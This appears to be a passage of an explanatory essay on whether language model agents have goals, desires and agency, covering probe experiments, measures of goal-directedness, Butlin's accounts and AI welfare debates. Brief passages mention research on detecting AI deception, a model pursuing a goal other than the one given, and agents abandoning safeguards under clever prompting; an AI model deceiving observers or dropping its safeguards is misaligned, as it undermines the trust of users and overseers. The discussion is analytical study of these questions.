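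A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in all the network's layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. They have not yet shown that the map they decoded steers the agent. Even if it does, a map that marks the goal square is closer to a belief about where the goal is than to a desire to reach it, and the evidence for that desire is still the agent's movement to the goal.

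### Ability and the use of ability

The agent's accuracy fell as the grids grew, which could mean either that it was less able to reach the goal in large grids or that it was less directed towards it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by defining goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards its given goal.

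Suppose a model can do every part of a task well when asked for each part separately, and that these abilities together would give it a 90% chance of success. Guessing would give it 10%. If the model succeeds in 50% of attempts at the whole task, it has achieved half of the improvement over guessing that its abilities allow:

(0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5

A weaker model that also succeeds half the time, but whose abilities would give it only a 50% chance of success, would score 1. It would count as fully goal-directed, unlike the stronger model, even though both perform equally well.

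Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed. According to Arghal and colleagues, this measure of goal-directedness is distinct from performance and fairly consistent across tasks.

An agent that can fetch a key, open a door and reach the goal without fail is able to walk past a key it doesn't need, so inability probably doesn't explain its detours to the useless key. Kraishan's results are harder to classify. A model that would spot a wrong value when asked about it directly, but passes over it in the middle of a task, has the ability and isn't using it. Kraishan didn't test the same models both ways, so we can't tell how many of the wrong values were missed for this reason.

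Everitt and colleagues' measure takes the goal as given, so a model that ignored its instructions and used all its abilities to pursue another goal would get a low score.

### What does a chatbot want?

Another question is what goal a language model has when nobody has given it one. Dennett's view is a form of interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that it allows very simple systems to have beliefs and desires. They began with the opposing idea that a language model is like a photocopier, which passes on what people have written without contributing anything. It is hard to explain how a model can make up a new name and use it to refer to something new if that idea is right, but easy if the model has beliefs and intentions.

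Interpretationism leaves open which desires to attribute to the model. One candidate is the desire to predict text accurately, because most of the training rewarded that. But after an error message, many continuations of the text are likely, including ones in which the agent gives up, so attributing this desire gives us little basis for predicting its next step. If we instead attribute a desire to help the user, we can predict that the agent will look for another way to save the report. A third option is that the model is playing a character and the desires belong to the character.

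A model's own reports of what it wants don't settle which desires an observer should attribute to it. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* tested whether models produce better work when it would lead to outcomes they had said they preferred when choosing between two. The quality of their work didn't change. It did change when the instructions urged them to try harder, asked them to play a role or suggested that the task was harmful. An observer would do better to attribute to the models a desire to do as instructed than any of the desires they reported.

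The same behaviour can also be either a learned reaction or an attempt to bring something about. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares models with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door open. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. The paper recommends similar tests for language models, changing what the model has reason to believe and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Devaluing a rat's food is the same kind of test, but it changes a desire instead of a belief.

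Another worry is that the agent's desires belong to somebody else, as they did with the Martians' puppets. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers who defend beliefs and desires in language agents, answer it with their Reality Requirement. According to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, this requirement excludes anything whose every movement is explained by someone else's beliefs and desires about that movement. It rules out a marionette but not a language model agent, because nobody had beliefs or desires about the particular command the agent would try after finding the folder read-only.

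### Prediction, reinforcement and reflection

On Butlin's historical view, whether a model is an agent depends on how it learned. In 2022, Butlin denied that purely predictive language models are agents, for much the same reason as with AlexNet. In training, the model's predictions don't change the text it sees next. When people use the model to write a long passage, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, but the model never learned to take advantage of this.

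Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning. Each command changed what the model saw next, and the reward depended on completing the task. By Butlin's standard, this training makes the model a good candidate for being an agent, even when its weights are frozen. A model that learned only to predict records of other agents' commands would not be a good candidate, however similar its behaviour.

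According to the lecture slides, Butlin's later paper *The Agency in Language Agents* (2024) holds that an agent must be able to produce outputs explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value. A system has this sensitivity if it modifies itself in response to information about its goals, so that it becomes more likely to do what serves them over several steps. The slides also report his verdicts on four kinds of system.

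| System | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot trained only to predict text | Borderline, depending on how well it learns from its transcript |
| Chatbot also trained by reinforcement on people's ratings | Yes, with the reservation that it learned from single replies, not whole conversations |
| Simulated townspeople with memories, goals and periodic reflection | Yes |
| Reflexion, which writes down lessons from failed attempts and tries again | Clearly yes |

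The simulated townspeople are 25 characters in a small virtual town. A program repeatedly gives a language model one character's biography, goals, recent observations and most relevant memories, prompts it for the character's next action, and records what happens. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others and coordinated the event.

Reflexion stores what it learns in notes rather than in the network's connections, so on Butlin's later account, monitoring through a transcript can contribute to agency. Agency on this account also depends on more than the network's history. A network that learned only to predict text might not be an agent when it runs alone, but might become part of one when a runtime lets it record its failures and use the record.

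### Several goals at once

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, don't draw a single line between agents and other systems. They describe seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

1. representing its surroundings, itself and the actions available to it
2. having goals and directing resources towards them
3. expecting some actions to be more valuable than others
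4. choosing on that basis
5. planning and monitoring itself as it carries out a plan
6. learning from differences between what it expected and what happened
7. doing all of this without outside control

A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room scores low on this scheme, but Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that it is a limited agent. A language model agent scores higher on planning, though people usually set its goals. Its place on the sixth scale is unclear, because that scale covers both detecting a mismatch and revising expectations. The agents that Kraishan and Singh tested often detected a mismatch without revising their expectations. When they did revise an expectation, the revision existed only in the transcript and would have been lost with it.

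Shea, in *Representation and Agency* (2026), adds another dimension, how well a system's goals fit together. A person at a buffet wants to eat and also wants to keep the respect of friends. If they kept switching which goal they gave up for the other, they would achieve neither. Shea argues that agents need a fairly consistent way of trading goals off against each other, and that this need grows as a system's ways of pursuing goals become more sophisticated.

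Accounts like Dennett's require some coherence, since nobody could predict a thoroughly incoherent system by attributing goals to it. Accounts that look for goals inside the system don't require it, because a network could contain real representations of several conflicting goals. The agent that detoured towards a useless key was slightly incoherent in this sense, although it still reached the goal square in almost every run.

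Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating language model agents as normal agents, which can maintain coherent goals and adapt from one context to another. In their view, these agents inherit the unpredictability of the models they are built on, and the tendencies to make things up and to abandon their safeguards under clever prompting. A transcript can help an agent stay coherent because it includes the agent's earlier decisions, but it doesn't make two copies of the agent with different transcripts agree.

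### Why it matters for moral status

Whether a language model agent counts as an agent could affect how people ought to treat it. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious, robustly agentic or both in the near future. They think either kind of system might have interests that matter morally, and that AI companies should start preparing for this.

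Robust agency requires much more than minimal agency. Shea takes the term to mean having real internal representations of certain kinds and calculating with them in various ways. Neither a robot vacuum cleaner nor a frozen game-playing network that qualifies as a minimal agent on Butlin's account has to do any of this. So showing that a system pursues a goal, or even that it corrects its errors on the way, doesn't show that it has interests.

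Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some language agents already have wellbeing. They claim that most leading theories of mind imply that these agents have desires, and that on some leading theories of wellbeing, satisfying an individual's desires makes its life go better. They think there is a significant chance that they are right, and compare the situation to a button that pays $10 but has a 10% chance of torturing a real person rather than a dummy, which they think nobody should press.

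Butlin agrees that many language agents are agents and represent goals, but denies that these goals amount to desires. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with a state that makes him turn on every radio he finds, though he sees no value in doing so. That state combines with his beliefs to produce action, as a desire does, but it seems to give him no reason to act. Butlin thinks a desire must also figure in practical reasoning, and that an agent must acquire and change its desires in ways that tend to make them coherent.

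One of those ways is frustration, which can lead a person to give up a desire that keeps conflicting with others. This requires a further kind of monitoring, in which a bad result changes what the agent wants as well as what it does next. According to the lecture slides, the simulated townspeople lack this kind of monitoring because their designers fixed their goals and they reflect only on their memories. The agent with the read-only folder is similar. It can find another place to save the report, but the error message gives it no reason to stop wanting the report saved.
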